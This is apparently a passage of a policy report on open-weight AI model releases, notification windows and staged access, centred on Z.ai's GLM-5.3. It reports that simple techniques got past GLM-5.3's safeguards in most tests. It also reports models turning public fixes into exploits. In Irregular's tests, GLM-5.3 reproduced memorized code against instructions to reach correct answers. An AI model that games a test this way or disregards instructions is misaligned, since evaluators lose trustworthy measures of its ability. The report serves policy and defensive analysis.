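One source of time for defenders is the notification window. The developer of the open-weight model chooses its length, which may be short. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and give selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

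The other source of advance notice is the *diffusion lag*, the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. It usually lasts months, and nobody sets its length. Anthropic announced its closed model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and Z.ai's two-week delay ended on August 28. Defenders who could use Mythos from the first day had about 143 days before people could download a model with similar skill at building attacks. Z.ai's delay provided only 14 of those days, and most of the other 129 were much less useful to defenders without access to Mythos.

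### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and offered it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation among the first participants. The programme started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would join, including some in power, water and health care.

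By May 22, the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures show where the work slowed down. In the table, "serious" means high or critical severity.

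| Stage of the open-source work, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos found | 23,019 |
| Findings that Mythos rated serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked findings that were real flaws | 1,587 |
| Checked findings that were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

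Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic reported some of these without checking them first, because maintainers had asked for them directly, so the severity of those flaws is the model's estimate.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has a sound reason to withhold details of individual flaws, since describing an unfixed one would expose the software's users. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the 10,000 flaws are.

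The low number of fixes has less suspicious possible explanations. Most of the 90 days that Anthropic allows for a repair remained, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

A longer list of flaws does little to help a volunteer who is already behind. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That count isn't limited to serious flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75. Still, Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own software, while open-source fixes usually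 depend on volunteers.

A developer planning a notification window could therefore help open-source projects more by paying people to check findings and write fixes than by extending the window by a week. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In July 2026, the British government's institute, UK AISI, measured the diffusion lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Researchers gave open-weight and closed models the same tests, matched each open-weight model with the closed model whose results were most similar, and counted the months between the two models' releases.

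The main test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest required some technical background, and the eight hardest typically require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

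The researchers also ran the models on simulated computer networks. One resembled a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it required 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that an attacker would meet in a well-protected company.

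UK AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because the researchers did not optimize their setup for the open-weight models.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October, placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on an index of hacking ability. The lag may have grown since UK AISI's measurement, but a sudden advance by closed models could also explain the difference between the two results. UK AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen.

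Suppose the best closed model scores 50 on a test in February and a new one scores 80 in April. An open-weight model that scores 50 in June is four months behind. Another that scores 65 in August trails the best score by 15 points instead of 30, but it is six months behind because the last closed model it has caught up with is still February's. The scores are invented, but the dates fit those for the GLM models. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's August launch is January or February, and UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from February on its narrow tasks.

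The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found that, compared with private benchmarks, public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The American institute CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

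A model can be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference could easily be due to chance. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

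Defenders should therefore plan around the shortest credible lag for the ability that threatens them, because planning around an average could leave them too little time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. Less than four months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that such models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 is only one Chinese model, not evidence that many companies have caught up, but a defender who had planned to be ready by December, the early end of that forecast, would have been too late for it.

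### Getting fixes to users

Defenders can also lose the benefit of advance notice if they publish fixes long before users receive them, a delay called the patch gap. During that time, attackers can use a published fix to build an attack, which security researchers call an N-day exploit.

Building an exploit used to take experts a long time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. They gave the AI model Mythos 18 published fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. It produced working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour. Fixes reached users in a release a median of 19 days after appearing in Mozilla's public code.

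That experiment left out the rest of the browser, including protections that a real attacker would have to get past. But Mythos also succeeded with eight of 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is private, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a similar experiment at Epoch AI with GLM-5.3 and the full Firefox browser. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only information available when each came out. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Setting up the experiment cost much more, and the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome without success.

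The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate flaw that wasn't public, so this alarming result doesn't mean that a published fix is always enough for an attack. Mozilla fixed the flaw on October 27 after the researchers reported it, which should make later attacks harder.

These experiments give defenders a reason to finish early. Suppose a maintainer publishes a fix two days before a capable model's weights come out, and users receive it 19 days after publication. For 17 days, attackers can use the model to study the fix before users have it. If the maintainer publishes the fix three weeks before the weights come out, users have it before most attackers have the model. The developer should therefore ask maintainers both when their fixes will be ready and when users will receive them.

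If a repair takes two weeks, Glasswing's average, and delivery takes 19 days, Firefox's median, then one serious flaw would take 33 days to repair and deliver. That is more than twice Z.ai's two-week delay, and it assumes the maintainer already has a checked report and no other flaws waiting. Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates, so delivery should be faster now. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which shortens the patch gap but is hard for projects that do all their work in public.

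Firefox is an easy case because it updates itself. Xiao and colleagues warn that medical devices and industrial control systems often wait for scheduled maintenance or depend on their manufacturer for updates, so a few weeks' notice may not be enough to get a fix installed. Operators can still use the time to add protections that don't depend on a particular fix. Anthropic recommends measures such as stricter default network settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs that help detect an intrusion.

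### Would an open-weight Mythos have been manageable?

A long head start for defenders would be less valuable if the world could have coped with Mythos's weights being public in April 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about AI in the newsletter Interconnects, revisits his argument from earlier in October that the world would have been "more or less fine". He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open-weight Mythos to cause more security incidents and speed up existing trends, but not to cause a sudden leap in danger.

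According to a summary in 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, Lambert also argued that reproducing a model's real-world performance takes computing power and the right tools as well as the weights. The Firefox experiment partly supports him, since most of its cost was in preparation and testing. But once someone has done that work and shared it, others can repeat the attack for much less.

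By October 30, some people were calling the month "Black October" because of a series of serious vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell. Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was now "nervous about it". He doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly change that the software industry would have to make in a hurry, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability.

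Lambert also noted that finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. He took reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

The weakness in his original argument is the comparison between April and September. When GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had been using Mythos for nearly five months. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, most defenders would have had no head start. A quiet September could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked.

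The Glasswing figures are mixed evidence. Mozilla's 271 fixes suggest that well-staffed organisations used the time well. But if the other open-source projects kept fixing flaws as slowly as they had by May, the head start helped them less, and the quiet September would be better evidence for Lambert's view. Anthropic's September account of GLM-5.3 repeats that more than 10,000 vulnerabilities were found, but the number fixed would be more useful for settling this question.

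A month is also a short time to judge the effect of a release. Intruders may stay hidden for longer than that, and nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies of GLM-5.3. "Black October" is weak evidence against Lambert because, although disclosures show that people are finding more flaws, many of those people are defenders, as with PHP2Shell.

Saxe argues for greater concern in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Criminal hacking involves many tasks, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network, and no single task holds most of it back. A model that criminals run privately could help with several of them at once. This weakens Lambert's point about the many steps between an exploit and real harm, because AI may make the other steps easier too. Irregular's tests partly support Saxe. GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 attacks, but Irregular had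 never recorded a better result from an open-weight model, and the model refused none of the tasks.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison. The exact percentage hardly matters for a downloaded copy, because its owner can remove the safeguards.

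### Open weights in defenders' hands

Publishing weights also gives defenders a tool. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, so that a few closed-model companies don't control them. The company said that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). These are Z.ai's own figures, and they count flaws found, which is easier than fixing them.

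Defenders can run an open-weight model privately on their own machines, and no provider can change or withdraw it while they are using it. It can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

The model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, thinks this is overstated because defenders adapt too slowly, and says a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

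Papadatos has the better argument about the first weeks after a release. Attackers and defenders get the weights on the same day, but an attacker needs only one useful flaw, while defenders have to find and repair many and then wait for users to update. Early access through the developer's service would let defenders use the model without giving it to attackers. The benefit to defenders is therefore a good reason to publish the weights eventually, but not to skip the notification window.

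Advance notice helps only defenders who can get early access, and most can't. Glasswing had about 200 participating organisations after its June expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. A longer window will mostly benefit organisations that already have access, and can leave smaller ones further behind, unless the developer brings in more defenders as it goes on.

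### Biological misuse

Advance notice is much less useful against biological misuse, because nobody can send out a patch that makes people immune to a disease. The diffusion lag is also less certain in biology. UK AISI warns that its estimates of the lag apply only to hacking, though SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, and CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with.

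With advance warning, companies that make DNA to order could check customers and orders more carefully, perhaps within weeks. Public health laboratories could look harder for unusual outbreaks, and governments could review their stocks of medicines and protective equipment. These steps might make a biological attack harder or limit its damage, but none would remove the danger the way a software update removes a flaw.

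Stronger defences take far longer to build than a typical notification window allows. The first covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval. That was exceptionally fast, and their makers knew which virus they were fighting. A general warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't give vaccine makers a specific pathogen to target. A more specific warning might help them, but if it leaked, an attacker could learn from it what to try.

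The diffusion lag may be more useful here than a few weeks' notice. If a closed model is the first to show a dangerous biological ability, governments could improve DNA screening and disease monitoring in the months before an open-weight model catches up. Even then, a developer would have no clear point at which to call defenders ready, because there would be no equivalent of the day when most users have installed an update.

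A developer whose tests reveal a serious biological danger should not count on a notification window to make the release safe. The developer can warn people who can act on the information, but its main protection is to keep the weights private while it still can.

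## Releasing access in stages before the weights

A developer can let people use a model before publishing its weights. It can start with a few vetted partners, then open a monitored public service, then let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, and publish the weights last. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can still withdraw access or decide not to release them. This makes staged access useful when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, provided that the developer learns from each stage and is prepared to stop.

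OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. It announced the model in February but published only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November, nearly nine months after the announcement. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By November, two other researchers had already trained and published a model of the same size, and critics had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

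OpenAI released progressively larger versions of its model, and anyone could download each one as soon as it appeared. The company could watch how people used a weaker version before releasing a stronger one, but it couldn't withdraw either. The stages that developers discuss today control access to a single model, so they can reverse every step except the last, the release of the weights.

### What each stage can teach

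In its July 2026 policy statement on open weights, Thinking Machines gives each stage a purpose. Vetted defenders get the model first so they can find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Their work also shows the developer what the model can do to real software, which test puzzles don't show. If they use the model on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off their access at any time, but it can't take back attacks the model has already written for them. Partners chosen for their good behaviour reveal little about how other people would misuse the model.

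The developer should stay at this stage if the model exceeds a danger level set before testing, or if partners keep finding serious flaws faster than anyone can fix them. A closed-model developer can stay there indefinitely. According to Baptista and Chen, in August 2026 Anthropic was offering Mythos 5, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the hacking safeguards, only to vetted organisations.

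A monitored public service shows how strangers use the model. The developer can ban accounts, tighten filters or restore an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But if the developer has announced a date for releasing the weights, a patient criminal has reason to wait and then run the model in private, so a few weeks without serious misuse on the public service are weak evidence of safety. The filters' records may be more informative. If the filters regularly block dangerous requests that the model would otherwise have carried out, the developer should not publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

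Hosted fine-tuning comes closest to showing what people will do with open weights. Customers supply the training data and choose how to train the model, but the altered weights stay on the provider's machines. The provider can watch what customers do, close an account and delete the altered copy. Thinking Machines acknowledges that this stage carries more risk than an ordinary API. If any customer or tester trains the model past the danger level, the developer should not go on to release the weights, because anyone with the skill and computing power could then do the same unsupervised.

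Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend this stage, but it makes a reasonable case that the stage provides most of the benefits of openness. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and a hosted service could support that kind of work. Users would therefore lose less if a developer unsure about publishing the weights waited at this stage rather than an earlier one. A hospital that must keep its records on its own machines would still have to wait for the weights.

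Once the weights are public, far more people can test the model, and the developer may learn more than it did in all the earlier stages. But it can apply those lessons only to its next model.

### No agreed rule for stopping

Thinking Machines says that its stages need not end with publishing the weights and that access should widen "only when the evidence supports it". But it leaves open what evidence would be enough, how uncertainty should affect the decision, which changes should pause the process, and how to measure whether defenders are ready. It plans to publish its access criteria and stop conditions later.

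A developer that has announced a release will probably go ahead unless something stops it, particularly if rivals are releasing models too. It could reverse that default by writing down, before the first stage of access, which results would allow the next stage and who will judge them. If the results were unclear, access would stay as it was.

The developer would also need to set a date for reviewing the decision. Thinking Machines warns that stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. It also expects some models that are too risky to release today to become safer to release as defences improve.

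### The GLM-5.3 release

Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, that it would delay releasing the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 (2026) says the model's hacking ability developed "faster than we expected".

Z.ai was partly responsible for this because, according to Axios, it deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. In Z.ai's tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning flaws into attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Z.ai had not intended the ExploitBench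 improvement. A developer that tests only for the skill it trained could miss a more dangerous one that developed alongside it.

Selected security partners received the model first, in controlled environments. Z.ai also said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. This restriction could last only as long as Z.ai controlled every copy. DeepLearning.AI's article contrasts these temporary limits with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

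Accounts differ on whether ordinary customers could use GLM-5.3 during the two weeks. Axios describes access for selected partners only, and Tse and colleagues write that broader access and the API came after the partners' evaluation. But IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported on August 14 that the model was going live in Z.ai's coding tool that day, and DeepLearning.AI's article, written while the weights were private, lists subscriptions and API prices.

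Z.ai probably opened the model for ordinary coding early and kept the sensitive security functions for its partners. If so, the first two stages overlapped, and the partners' findings came too late for Z.ai to use them in deciding when to open the public service. That would be a smaller mistake than publishing the weights too early, because Z.ai could still have shut the service down.

### When the weights came out

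Sources date the release of the weights to August 25, 28 or 29. The Italian technology company noze read the August 25 date from the model's Hugging Face page on September 2 and concluded that Z.ai had released the weights three days early. On August 29, IT Home reported that Z.ai had announced the release the previous evening.

August 28 is almost certainly correct. On August 27, TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported the release of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. DeepLearning.AI's article mentions that release but describes the main model's weights as still to come. Z.ai may have created the Hugging Face page on August 25 and kept it hidden until the launch. August 29 is the day after the announcement.

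The delay therefore lasted 14 days, or ten business days, half the 20 that the European code gives as an example of an appropriate testing period.

The delay applied only to the larger model. By September 2, Hugging Face had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash, nearly five times the larger model's 94,403. Z.ai's model card gives no hacking scores for Flash. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking ability, Z.ai undermined the delay by publishing Flash first, though the lost head start would have been short.

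Z.ai kept some control over the main model after release through its licence, which requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they offer the model as a service. These companies are among the best equipped to monitor their customers, and the review does not cover criminals who run private copies.

### What the partners tested

*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the organisations that worked with Z.ai before the announcement, including researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They helped test the model on real software, where it found the 2,436 flaws that Z.ai advertised. The article does not say whether these organisations also tested it during the two-week delay.

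Z.ai had promised to use the delay for safety evaluation and for "hardening" the model, as IT Home put it in Chinese. When the weights came out, Z.ai said it had spent two extra weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation. But the model card contains only capability scores and instructions for running the model. Neither the card nor the framework that Z.ai later wrote with Concordia AI describes what the partners tested, what they found or what Z.ai changed as a result.

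Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partners approved the final version, found nothing serious, or raised concerns that Z.ai overruled. Z.ai could have cleared up much of this doubt with a one-page summary that left out the details of any unfixed flaws.

### What later tests found

Several organisations, including Japan's AI Safety Institute, published assessments of GLM-5.3 after its weights were public. The institute found that the model was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). This fits Z.ai's own figures.

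| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the weights |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | −14 |
| August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights | 0 |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment | 20 |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its tests | 32 |
| October 29 | News outlets report Irregular's tests | 62 |
| October 30 | Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes its assessment | 63 |

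Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If CAISI began its tests when the weights came out, it took no more than 20 days to publish. At the same speed, with access from August 14, it could have published by September 3. A delay of three weeks instead of two might therefore have let Z.ai see CAISI's assessment before deciding whether to release the weights. But Z.ai, a Chinese company, would have had to give an American government agency early access, which may have been harder than waiting another week.

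Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests and concluded that these weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals. Both the result and the conclusion suit Anthropic's interests, because it competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own most capable hacking model.

The result is believable because the security firm Irregular used the version that Z.ai had officially released, and the model refused none of the firm's attack tasks. However, Anthropic's conclusion relies too heavily on safeguards. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people can get around these safeguards once they host the model themselves.

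The later tests also suggest that two weeks of hardening had little effect on how readily the model helps an attacker. Nobody has published a comparison of the model before and after the delay, so the model may have been even easier to misuse at first.

Irregular found another problem that could affect how testers measure such models. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code it had memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular told it not to.

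CyberGym also uses known flaws in existing software, so GLM-5.3 may have scored higher there by recalling its training data. Z.ai restricted internet access and removed the code's revision history to prevent cheating, but neither measure stops a model from using what it learned in training. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so GLM-5.3's rank among its rivals may still be about right. But the ranking doesn't show how well the model can attack unfamiliar software, which a tester needs to know when deciding whether it is safe to publish.

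### What two weeks achieved

The delay gave the public two weeks' warning that an open-weight model with strong hacking skills was coming. It also kept the weights from attackers while the partners worked. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). A service like this lets software maintainers benefit from a model early even if they aren't vetted partners.

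Two weeks was less than half the 33 days estimated in the previous section for repairing one serious flaw and getting the fix to users. Some maintainers may have had longer, because Z.ai's partners had been finding flaws before August 14. But a maintainer who first heard of a flaw through OpenVuln would probably not have got a fix to users before the weights came out.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so attackers already had the base on which Z.ai built GLM-5.3. But few of them could have repeated Z.ai's training, which used dozens of times as many long practice tasks as before, and certainly not within two weeks. The delay therefore briefly kept the results of that training from them.

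Some people doubted that the danger justified a delay. After OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on August 17 that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", DeepLearning.AI's article responded that the alarm might exceed the threat. It cited a July evaluation of Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, by the American and British government institutes. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so in an average of 20.

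This is good evidence about Kimi K3 but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. Developers that rely on tests of the last open-weight model may underestimate the danger of the next one.

### Was the delay marketing?

A company can make its product sound impressive by calling it too dangerous to release immediately. Z.ai announced the delay alongside benchmark scores that put GLM-5.3 ahead of American models at finding flaws, and it was already selling access to its models by subscription. It also named the release date before the delay began and then kept to it. This looks more like a launch schedule than a decision that depended on test results.

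Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. By late June, they had risen more than 2,000% since the company's stock market listing in January. A one-day fall can have many causes, and the announcement could still have been meant as advertising even if it didn't impress investors at first.

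Other evidence supports Z.ai's stated reason. Later tests confirmed that the model was unusually capable, so the company had a real danger to worry about. It also admitted publicly that it would lose control over how people changed or used the model, which a company would be unlikely to emphasise in an advertisement. Waiting also risked letting a rival release a better open-weight model first.

The delay could have been both sincere and good publicity. Z.ai's motive matters less than whether a bad test result would have changed the release date, and Z.ai has given outsiders no way to judge that. A developer that wants people to believe its next delay is sincere could say beforehand which test results would extend it, and publish the results afterwards.

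### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for deciding when to release open weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people strip the safeguards or train the model to cause harm | Publish the weights with normal documentation and follow-up |
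| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra protections | Restrict or stage access while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The developer places a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too risky while defences are weak and acceptable once they improve. Tse and colleagues also argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because everyone gets access at once and the developer can't supervise how they use the model.

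Under the zones, a developer normally releases a model of uncertain or moderate risk in stages, and may stop before publishing the weights. But Tse and colleagues give no test scores that separate the zones and no minimum period for any stage. They recommend a "holistic judgment" across the four factors. A developer eager to release a model could reach a judgment that favors release without breaking any rule in the framework.

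They also don't explain how a model moves from yellow to green. Time alone doesn't make a model safer, so the developer would have to remove a dangerous ability, find that the risk was lower than it had feared, or wait until defenders were better prepared. Better refusals would hardly count, because anyone with the weights can train them away.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not say which zone it was in. If it was yellow on August 14, something should have changed by August 28 to make it green. The hardening apparently left the safeguards weak, and two weeks gave defenders little time to prepare. The other possible reason is that the partners' tests were reassuring, which would be a good reason to publish the weights if Z.ai had shared the results.

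The framework states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Its source is Z.ai's own X post of August 14, two weeks before the weights came out, which can show what Z.ai planned but not that it finished the evaluations.

Tse and colleagues also call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The GLM-5.3 model card lists no such test, though Z.ai may have run one without publishing the results. Z.ai's next model will be the fairest test of its commitment, because the framework came out almost three months after the GLM-5.3 weights. Outsiders can then check whether Z.ai names a zone, reports the worst-case results and explains any move from yellow to green.

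### A six-week delay for a closed model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its latest model for six more weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was worried about people misusing the model and about the model acting without permission, for instance by hacking. The company's classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, were not yet good enough for such a capable model. Anthropic also restricted its own employees' use of the model.

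Anthropic's delay was three times as long as Z.ai's, even though only Anthropic could correct its model after launch. This doesn't prove that Z.ai should have waited six weeks, because the Anthropic model may be more dangerous and the two companies had different work to do. Classifiers on Anthropic's servers will keep protecting the model after launch, but an open-weight developer would gain little from spending six weeks on a classifier. It would do better to spend the time on worst-case tests and on helping defenders repair their software.

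Anthropic could have improved its safeguards after launch but chose to wait, which suggests that it expected some harm to happen too quickly to correct, or to be impossible to undo. An open-weight developer has the same worry about every harm its model could cause.

The two companies also planned to end their delays differently. Amodei said that Anthropic could wait longer if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Z.ai said it would complete its safety work before publishing, but it fixed the release date in advance. Anthropic's condition is better because the date depends on the work, although the company alone decides what counts as enough progress.

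METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. An open-weight developer could use a similar arrangement to let testers follow a model through each stage, so that they would not have to start again whenever access widens.

Anthropic's delay deserves the same suspicion as Z.ai's. Amodei hopes the delay will encourage competitors to support a broader slowdown, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution. Even so, if Anthropic launches in January and its classifiers fail, it can restrict the model again the same day. Z.ai had to be right about GLM-5.3's safety by August 28 because it could not recall the weights once they were released.

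## What governments ask for before release

No American, European or Chinese rule sets how many days must pass between finishing a model and publishing its weights, so Z.ai and Anthropic each chose how long to wait. Governments ask for notice, test results or early access, but most of what they ask for is either due on the day of release or voluntary.

| Rules | Who hears, and when | Testing | Power to stop a release | Open weights |
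|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Voluntary | None under the order's review scheme | Reportedly left out in August 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | The European Commission, within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross a threshold | Required above the threshold | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Covered above the threshold |
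| California, SB 53 | The public, by the day of release | Large developers follow their own published plan | None | Covered |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The public, by the day of release | Much as in California | None | Covered |
| China, generative AI measures | The internet regulator, before a public service opens | Required for the service | Yes, for the service | Publishing weights alone doesn't trigger the rules |

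### Thirty days in the United States

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether an unreleased model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides based on the model's hacking ability, which agencies measure with classified tests. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

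The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. That period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. This would suit a staged release, since partners could have the model for weeks before the weights came out. But the developer can offer fewer days or none. Even the full 30 days include only 20 to 22 weekdays, about the length of the testing period that the European code gives as an example of an appropriate one.

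The order forbids officials to use its section on frontier models to require a licence or approval for new models, but it does not limit their other powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's closed models, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer could not disable an open-weight model worldwide after releasing it.

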